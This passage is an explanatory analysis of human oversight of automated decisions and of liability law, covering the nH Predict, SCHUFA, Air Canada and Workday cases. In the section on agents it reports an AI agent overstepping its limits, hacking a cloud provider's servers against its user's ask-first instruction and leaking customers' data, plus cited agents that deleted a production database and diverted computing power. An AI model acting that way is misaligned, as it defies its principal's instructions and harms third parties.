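The families of two members who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used nH Predict in place of physicians. Other plaintiffs joined them in an amended complaint in April 2024. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two are based on documents in which the insurer told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The case therefore depends on whether the insurer kept a promise of human judgment, and the program's accuracy matters only indirectly.

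The best-known number in the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that the insurer knew its model "has a 90% error rate" (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). According to a summary by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, that figure is based on a further allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal.

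The share of denials overturned on appeal is not the program's error rate. Suppose an insurer's program issues 1,000 denials, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. The insurer has lost 90% of the appeals, but only 18 of the 1,000 denials have been shown to be wrong, and nobody has examined the other 980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%, although some patients with strong cases will be too ill to appeal.

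The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required the insurer to hand over records about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, how the company evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The insurer may withhold the source code and data. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because it adopted both together, the increase alone does not show whether naviHealth's management or the program caused it.

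The plaintiffs also claim that customers paid a "price premium" for their plans (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under that theory, members overpaid if they paid for a physician's decision and got a program's instead, even if that decision was right.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In her May 2026 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the insurer to amend its defence, moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose a new timetable.

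### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their side of the case and contest the result.

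A bank could try to evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer approve every recommendation with a click. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they finalised in 2018. They said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not tell the applicant how it weighted the information, and argued that it only produced scores while its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated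 decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which it generally could not give because it would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The baker has the same problem with his bank and its software firm. If he trades in his own name and European law applies to him, the officer's two years without an override would help the baker argue that the score was the decision.

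The ruling does not specify how often a customer must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. If the baker's case falls under the contract exception, Article 22 entitles him to human intervention, but how much that helps him depends on the quality of the review.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies before anyone complains. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

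These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 covers most of what a loan officer would need, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Even if a bank trained its officers, warned them about automation bias and let them reject scores, they might still miss most of the system's errors. The research on aviation suggests the warning would do little.

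### What reviewers catch

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He thought the policies could do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public examine that evidence.

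Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

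This is mildly encouraging for cases where the machine is not good enough, since people who know more than the machine seem able to tell when to ignore it. But most of the experiments tested people who used an AI system's advice to make a decision, which is a different job from that of an officer who gets a finished recommendation and three minutes to object. The systems were also much weaker than those of 2026, so people probably outperform AI systems in fewer cases now.

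More recent experiments are not much more encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Similarly, the managers Wiles and colleagues tested missed most of the planted errors.

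Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky studied a different arrangement in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), using an online fact-checking task. Participants gave the AI system's predictions too little weight overall, yet put in less effort when the system was confident. The best policy was to let the system decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the system's predictions added almost no benefit.

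If a bank copied this policy, its officers would have more time for each file they saw. But a system can be confident and wrong. It might confidently predict failure from six months without sales, and the baker's file would then never reach an officer. The bank would therefore also need to send officers a random sample of the confident decisions.

### Meaningful human control

A reviewer who misses errors might still give the public somebody to hold responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven considered what this takes in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which mainly concerns weapons and self-driving cars. They argued that having a person near the controls is not enough. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

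1. Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes the people and rules around the software. For a nursing home patient, the most relevant reason is whether she still needs skilled care every day. Tracking requires that payment continue if she does and stop if she does not, even if nH Predict gives the same estimate in both cases. If UnitedHealth's description is accurate, the physician's individual review ensures this. If the former employees are right, a coordinator could see that a patient needed more time, but the target discouraged the coordinator from arguing for it, and the physician might not read the coordinator's notes. The system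 would then respond more to the estimate than to the patient's need for care.

An insurer's wish to save money is also a human reason, and by the employees' account the arrangement tracked it closely. The condition is therefore of little use without a rule about which reasons count. Medicare's coverage criteria provide such a rule, because an insurer must pay for care that meets them, whatever it costs. A private bank has no such criteria for loans and would have to write its own.

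Tracing is harder to apply to the people who reviewed these cases. The coordinators knew the patients and had a fair idea of the algorithm's limits, but they could not issue a denial, and Lynch used to tell families that she was only a messenger. A physician who read the whole file meets the tracing condition and can fairly be held responsible. One who signed without reading it may have understood very little about the decision, but he is to blame for that if he had time to read the file.

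Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be someone other than the reviewer. The manager who set the 1% target knew what the algorithm estimated and could have worked out how the target would affect coordinators' judgment. If the employees' account is correct, that manager is at least as clearly responsible for an early denial as anyone who handled the patient's file. A reviewer without real control does not close the responsibility gap, and she may become a moral crumple zone for the manager.

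### What a reviewer needs

To meet the knowledge condition, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine and time to examine the case, so that she can tell when an output is wrong. To meet the control condition, she needs the authority to refuse the output without being penalized for it. If any of these is missing, she will catch fewer errors and be less to blame for the ones she misses.

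In a seven-hour day, a reviewer has 21 minutes per file if she has 20 files, and three minutes if she has 140. The timing of the review also matters. Millam won her case about three months after her insurer stopped paying, and in the meantime she had to run up a bill to stay in the nursing home. A patient who had gone home instead could not have recovered the missed weeks of care.

Information is most useful to a reviewer when it covers something the machine left out, such as the baker's letter or a nurse's opinion that a patient would not be safe at home. In one training document, naviHealth told coordinators to answer such an opinion partly by pointing to the algorithm's comparison with similar patients, and suggested they ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company told STAT that it wanted to draw out evidence from the nursing home. The question is a good one if the coordinator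 is free to act on the answer, because a reviewer's job is to find how a patient differs from those in the database. A bank might also have its officers write down a provisional view before they see the score, although this would use up much of the time the machine saves.

The naviHealth coordinators had the authority to approve more care, but according to the former employees, managers questioned whether those who repeatedly departed from the algorithm needed retraining. Much smaller deterrents can also matter. If an officer has to write a page to reject a score but press only one key to accept it, she will probably accept some scores that she doubts. An institution can reduce this pressure by making both choices equally easy and by judging reviewers on whether they were right rather than how often they agreed with the machine.

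### Measuring the review

A bank can find out how many errors its officers catch by planting files whose recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. It would withdraw these files before anyone acts on them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Some of the planted errors should be as subtle as the flood. The bank should also include recommendations that look odd but are correct, to see how often officers overturn them.

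A small test can make human review look good enough when it is not. On the earlier figures, with errors that cost £10,000, reviewing the machine's output is better than leaving the decision to an officer only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of errors. If officers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%, so the bank would still not know whether its review was good enough. If they caught 200 of 400, the bank would know that it was, because the whole range, about 45% to 55%, would be above 40%.

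How often reviewers override the machine shows almost nothing by itself about whether human review works, but many institutions prefer this measure because they already have the records. The table gives four invented cases, each with 10,000 applications.

| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct outputs she wrongly overturns | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
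| 40 | 36 | 0 | 0.36% | 4 |
| 400 | 36 | 0 | 0.36% | 364 |
| 400 | 360 | 0 | 3.6% | 40 |
| 400 | 40 | 320 | 3.6% | 680 |

An override rate of 0.36% could mean that a careful reviewer is checking an excellent machine, or that a reviewer is missing nine-tenths of a poor machine's errors. A higher rate doesn't guarantee good review either. In the last case, the reviewer overrides the machine as often as the good reviewer in the case above, but her overrides are usually wrong, and the bank would have made fewer mistakes without her.

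The loan officer's record looks bad only because the machine is known to have made errors. If it had made none, never overriding it would have been correct. As it was, a reviewer who caught nine in ten of its errors would have overridden it more than 300 times in those two years.

The bank could learn more from its override records by comparing them with decisions on a random sample of files by officers who cannot see the score. If these officers disagreed with the machine on 8% of files, while officers who saw the score overrode it on 0.5%, the score would probably be influencing the second group's judgment. The first group might be wrong, so someone would still have to examine the disputed files.

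A similar comparison could help settle the argument about nH Predict. If the patients and the algorithm stayed the same when the target fell from 3% to 1%, but patients' stays moved closer to the algorithm's estimates, the target was probably affecting decisions about care. If the stays did not move closer, the insurer's claim that physicians decide each case independently would look stronger. The records of evaluations and pay that the court ordered the insurer to produce may help show how much the target mattered.

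Measuring the review also affects who is responsible for the errors that remain. A bank that has never tested its officers can say that it expected them to catch the machine's mistakes. Once the bank learns that they catch only four in ten, it knows that about 240 errors will get through in every 10,000 applications. If it then changes nothing, it can hardly blame the officer whose name is on the file.

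## What liability law can and cannot repair

A bank that knows its officers miss most of a machine's errors and changes nothing may have to pay for the harm as well as take the blame. A careful bank may have to pay too, since liability does not always require fault. But a victim still has to prove certain facts to get compensation, and those facts depend on the kind of claim.

### What a claimant has to prove

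| Kind of claim | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, in the course of the job; the employer then pays, however careful it was |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
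| Other strict liability | The defendant did something for which the law requires payment without fault, and it caused the harm |

The standard example of strict liability outside product law is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under its rule, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land must pay if it escapes and does damage, even if he was not negligent.

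The baker would struggle with all of these claims. A bank is generally free to refuse a loan, so a court is unlikely to find that it owed him a duty of care when it assessed his application. If the officer owed him no duty either, she was not negligent in a way that could make the bank vicariously liable. Product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and lending does not legally count as a dangerous activity. He also has no contract with the software firm, and a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it.

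### An agent that breaks into a server

AI agents make these claims harder even for people with an obvious injury. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through an invented case. IMDA brought together more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss who should pay when an agent does harm.

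In the example, company Y sells a personal assistant that can operate a computer. Alice lets it use a document containing her phone number and card details, which a cloud provider, Z, stores. Whenever she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details. Its written reasoning shows that it considered this a serious step and would normally have asked her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The hack keeps Z offline for longer and makes other customers' documents public, and thieves use some of them to steal identities.

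Z and its customers could try to sue Y for negligence, but they would first have to show that Y owed them a duty of care. Y had no dealings with the customers, and a duty to them would come close to a duty to everyone in the world. Some members of the group replied that companies that sell agents for large-scale use should expect to affect strangers.

The claimants would then have to show that someone was careless. Alice had told the agent to ask first, and having to watch it all night would defeat the purpose of using it. The firm that supplied the browser tool can say that the tool worked perfectly, since it clicked where the model's output specified. Y and the developer of the underlying model should have tested whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal acts, but nobody has settled how much testing is enough. Y had also warned users that the agent might do unexpected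 things, and a court might count that warning in Y's favour.

Causation is even harder to establish. The hack may have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or a combination of them. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions would have made no difference, but a model's account of its reasoning does not always match how it reached a decision. To investigate further, the victims would need access to code and training data that belong to the companies they are suing.

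Finally, the loss has to be of a foreseeable kind, though courts generally do not require anyone to foresee exactly how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might never have imagined the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. It is much harder to foresee that an agent booking a class would carry out a cyberattack. Some members of the group replied that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so those who build and use them have accepted the risk. Others thought this too vague, because the law requires a particular type of harm to be foreseeable.

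That disagreement may matter less as incidents accumulate. The paper cites an agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. After enough cases like these, a company could no longer call a break-in unforeseeable.

Other kinds of claim are also difficult. If a human assistant at Y had hacked the server while booking the class, Z could have argued that Y was vicariously liable for an employee's wrong. Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so there is no wrong for which Y could be vicariously liable. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses caused by AI. Even where such rules apply, a court would have to decide whether an agent is defective when nobody knows how to build one that never hacks a server. Some members found the escaping water in *Rylands*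 a useful analogy for an agent that exceeds its instructions, but others objected to treating agents as dangerous things.

Claims that depend on what someone knew pose another problem. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to undo the trades, arguing that the other side had known they were a mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he knew of no mistake, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the price as an error. The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent may make choices that no programmer considered.

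Most of the group thought that courts could handle many cases by adapting existing law, though many victims would lack the time and evidence needed. They did not settle who should pay when everyone took reasonable care and the agent did harm anyway, the case Matthias described in 2004.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A claim is much simpler when a company's system misleads its own customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets for both directions and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. The airline refused, though it later admitted that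 the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt claimed C$880 from the airline at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

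Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and described it as "a remarkable submission". This best-known version of the airline's argument is Rivers's paraphrase, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* and other accounts attribute it to the airline. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

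Air Canada supplied no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot, so the wrong answer was enough for Rivers to find a lack of reasonable care. In practice, this is close to strict liability. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot on thousands of fare questions might do better. The decision is also limited as a precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. According to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence.

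Moffatt also had advantages that few victims of automated decisions have: a screenshot of the wrong answer, a purchase from the company that gave it, and a loss that anyone could calculate from the fares.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

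Federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. But the main statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the company uses staff or software. The agent here is Workday itself, so the ruling does not treat the program as a legal person.

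Lin distinguished Workday from the makers of ordinary office software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At a hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that buy it. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, and if the law did not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that the agency theory is meant to address "the very gap" this would leave. The gap is only in liability, because the vendor in her example is obviously culpable.

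The case has since acquired more plaintiffs and more claims. The table gives their position after Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026.

| Claim | Position |
|---|---|
| Workday's tools disadvantage protected groups, whether or not it intended this (federal law) | Continues |
| Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed in 2024, but Mobley may ask to restore it if evidence emerges |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed in 2024 |
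| Discrimination under California's employment law | Continues |
| One plaintiff's claim that the tools screened her out because of her health | Continues |
| Another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American | Dismissed because she had no permission to add it |
| Workday is liable because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff | Dismissed for the same reason |

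The California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in that state, even though some applicants live elsewhere. Workday had also argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this argument and held that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the process. Direct liability matters when a vendor serves many employers, because an applicant may not know which of them relied on the tool and which looked at his file.

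HR Dive reports that the health claim concerns a woman with asthma who has survived cancer. She alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. In her rulings, Lin assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and considered whether the law would then give them a claim. The plaintiffs must still prove that Workday did what its customers would otherwise have done. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

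The next major question is whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age discrimination claims as a group. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class status on a wider range of claims, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday asked the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show it had used the tools on all of them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

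The plaintiffs' experts found that Workday's tools rejected Black applicants more often than chance would explain, by more than 18 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by a law firm that defends employers. The court has yet to test the experts' work. Chance is not a believable explanation for that result, but the difference in rejection rates could be large or small. If a tool rejected 80% of one million applicants in one group and 81% of one million in another, the difference would also be about 18 standard deviations. Even a difference of one percentage point could affect a great many people, because Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

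The baker could not use this kind of claim, because discrimination law protects people from disadvantage only on particular grounds, such as race, age and disability, and these do not include having had a flood.

### The European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims for harm involving AI systems easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. People who sue over someone's fault therefore still depend mainly on the ordinary law of each member state.

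The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, under which companies can be liable for harm from a defective product without being at fault. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

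The directive also addresses the excuse of the elevator manufacturer in Matthias's example, that the software had changed itself since delivery. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale.

A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the rules on evidence help in several ways:

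- If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because the product is technically complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

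Under the directive, the woman who had an unnecessary operation because a program reported cancer in her biopsy would not have to find the flaw in the program herself. She could ask for the maker's test results. If these were too complex to settle the matter, evidence that the program had probably failed might be enough.

The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A company cannot rely on its own ignorance if the defect was discoverable. Where the defence applies, the victim may again have nobody to compensate her.

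The directive would not help the baker or Mobley. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or the refusal of a loan. The baker's best claim in Europe would probably be under data protection law, which entitles people to compensation when a breach of its rules harms them. If the score was in effect the decision, and the bank denied him the human intervention he was entitled to, he could sue for that, but he would have to show that a proper review would have got him the loan.

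### Making the bank pay the full cost

Before anyone is harmed, liability can also influence which system an institution chooses. In the loan example, each error costs £10,000, of which the bank bears only £1,000. The table shows what the bank pays per application under different rules if every victim recovers the other £9,000.

| Rule | Officer, 2% errors | Machine, 4% errors | Machine, 1% errors |
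|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants bear their own losses | £70 | £40 | £10 |
| The bank pays for the machine's errors only | £70 | £400 | £100 |
| The bank pays for everyone's errors | £250 | £400 | £100 |

The bank compares the true costs only when it pays for errors by both the officer and the machine. It then uses whichever is better. A rule that applied only to machines would also do harm, because the bank would keep the officer even when a machine would make half as many mistakes.

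These results depend on victims recovering their losses. If the bank is liable for everyone's errors, it will prefer the officer to the worse machine only if it has to pay more than one victim in six. Wrongly refused applicants rarely know that the refusal was a mistake, so the real share could be far lower. If the bank paid only one in twenty, the machine would cost it £58 per application and the officer £79, so it would choose the machine. A court could restore the incentive by awarding each successful claimant £180,000, twenty times the loss, but that would be far more than compensation.

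The defendant must also be able to pay. Suppose a start-up with £500,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing £50 million of damage. The expected harm is £500,000 a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is £5,000. It would not spend £20,000 on a safeguard that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged risky firms more, but they would need a good estimate of the risk, and error rates are hard to know.

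Some members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability would treat companies that test their agents the same as those that don't. The Business Times column goes further and claims that companies would lose the incentive to test properly. But that incentive depends on the total a company pays, not on the payment for each accident. At £50,000 per accident, a careful firm that causes two a year pays £100,000, while a careless one that causes 20 pays £1 million. Testing that made this difference for £200,000 would be well worth the money.

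Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to consider whether each additional use of a machine is worth the risk, even when the firm is careful and would not be found at fault.

The worry about users is better founded, because Alice would have less reason to give her agent careful instructions if Y always paid for whatever it did. Open-ended liability might also keep useful products off the market, since an agent can harm many people who are far removed from its user. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, or capping the amount. A cap would make insurance easier to buy, but it would recreate the start-up's problem for any damage above the cap.

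Another proposal would let victims claim immediately from one designated company, which could then recover part of the compensation from the others. Z's customers would not have to work out whether the model or Y's design was at fault, because the companies that hold the evidence would argue about that among themselves. However, it is difficult to choose which company should have to pay first.

### Suing the machine

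When the right defendant is hard to find, the law could make the AI system itself a defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but the Commission did not take it up. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defends a more limited version, in which legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. Under this view, an AI system could be sued and make contracts without being conscious or having a vote.

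Leibo and colleagues take their model from how maritime law treats ships. A claimant can sue a ship and have a court seize it, and if the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell it. Nobody thinks the ship is to blame. Courts developed the procedure because owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies, while the ship was in the harbour. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its operating funds or stop its software.

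A ship is valuable, but a program may own nothing, and seizing one copy achieves little if there are others. The scheme would therefore need money to pay claims. A regulator might refuse to register an agent unless it held, say, £1 million in capital or insurance, and might forbid businesses to deal with unregistered agents.

The main objection is that legal personality would protect owners. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to avoid liability. If a company gave its agent £100,000 and the agent caused £2 million of damage, the victims would recover 5% of their losses and the company would keep its profits. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person, Moffatt might have won against a defendant with no money. Montgomery argues that because software is not a person, responsibility has to stay with the people and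 institutions that designed, bought and benefited from it.

Companies can already do something similar by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets, so the danger is not unique to AI. The danger also depends on whether victims can sue the system as well as its owner, or only instead of the owner. Seizing a ship does not in itself release an owner who can be found. If legal personality worked the same way, victims of an ownerless agent would have something to claim against, and nobody else would lose anything. But it would then be useful mainly for agents without a traceable owner, and banks, insurers and employers are easy to find.

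### Payment without an answer

Moffatt received C$812.02 but no explanation of why the chatbot had been wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need that information to decide the case.

Mobley and the other plaintiffs could win without learning much more. Mobley might be paid for 100 rejections and still not know the reason for any of them. The plaintiffs' remaining claims do not require them to prove that Workday intended to discriminate, so a judgment for them need not show that anyone there was culpable. In May 2026 a magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that legal privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it.

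Lawsuits sometimes produce explanations, and the records the insurer must hand over in the nH Predict case may provide some. But a private settlement, like Uber's after the Tempe crash, can end a case before a court examines such evidence in public.

Legislators who want both compensation and explanations face a difficult choice between negligence and strict liability. A negligence claim requires the victim to find out what went wrong and who was careless, which is why many victims cannot afford one. Strict liability spares them that work, but it gives courts less reason to ask how the decision was made. Legislators could add a separate duty to explain decisions, which data protection law already imposes to some extent.

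Suppose a new law made the bank compensate everyone it wrongly refused, and the baker received £9,000. If the machine wrongly refused only 1% of applicants and each received the same amount, the bank would pay an average of £90 per application and still do better than with its officer. It could treat these payments as a running cost, send the baker his money with a standard letter, and leave how the system treats floods unchanged.

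## Professionals who must check and sign

Lawyers and doctors have long taken responsibility for work that others draft for them. A lawyer who files an argument, or a doctor who issues a diagnosis, must answer for it to a court, a patient or a licensing body that can end her career. Many institutions now want to use AI in the same way, by having a machine write the draft and a licensed person check and sign it.

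Holding a professional responsible for work she signs is fair if she could have found the error with reasonable effort and was free not to sign. It works if the prospect of having to answer for errors makes her check the work. A licence can also help her refuse, because she can tell an impatient employer that her profession forbids her to file work she has not checked. The loan officer, who has no licence, cannot use that argument.

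### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, describes the duties of lawyers who use generative AI. They must understand what the tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. They need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. They must correct false statements they have made to a court. Lawyers who manage a firm must give it a clear policy on AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends checking a draft, but not for the time the tool saved her.

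England's High Court of Justice stated a similar duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. A lawyer who relies on someone else's research has the same duty, just as she would with a trainee's work.

The case began with a homeless man who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed his application. A pupil (trainee) barrister drafted his claim for Haringey Law Centre, a charity. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, although the statute only permits this.

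On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later he wrote that they did not exist. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked the pupil for copies. The pupil instead drafted a reply to the council, said she was still learning, and asked for someone to review it. The paralegal's supervisor, a solicitor, told the paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". In the letter, the law centre called the errors cosmetic and refused to explain them.

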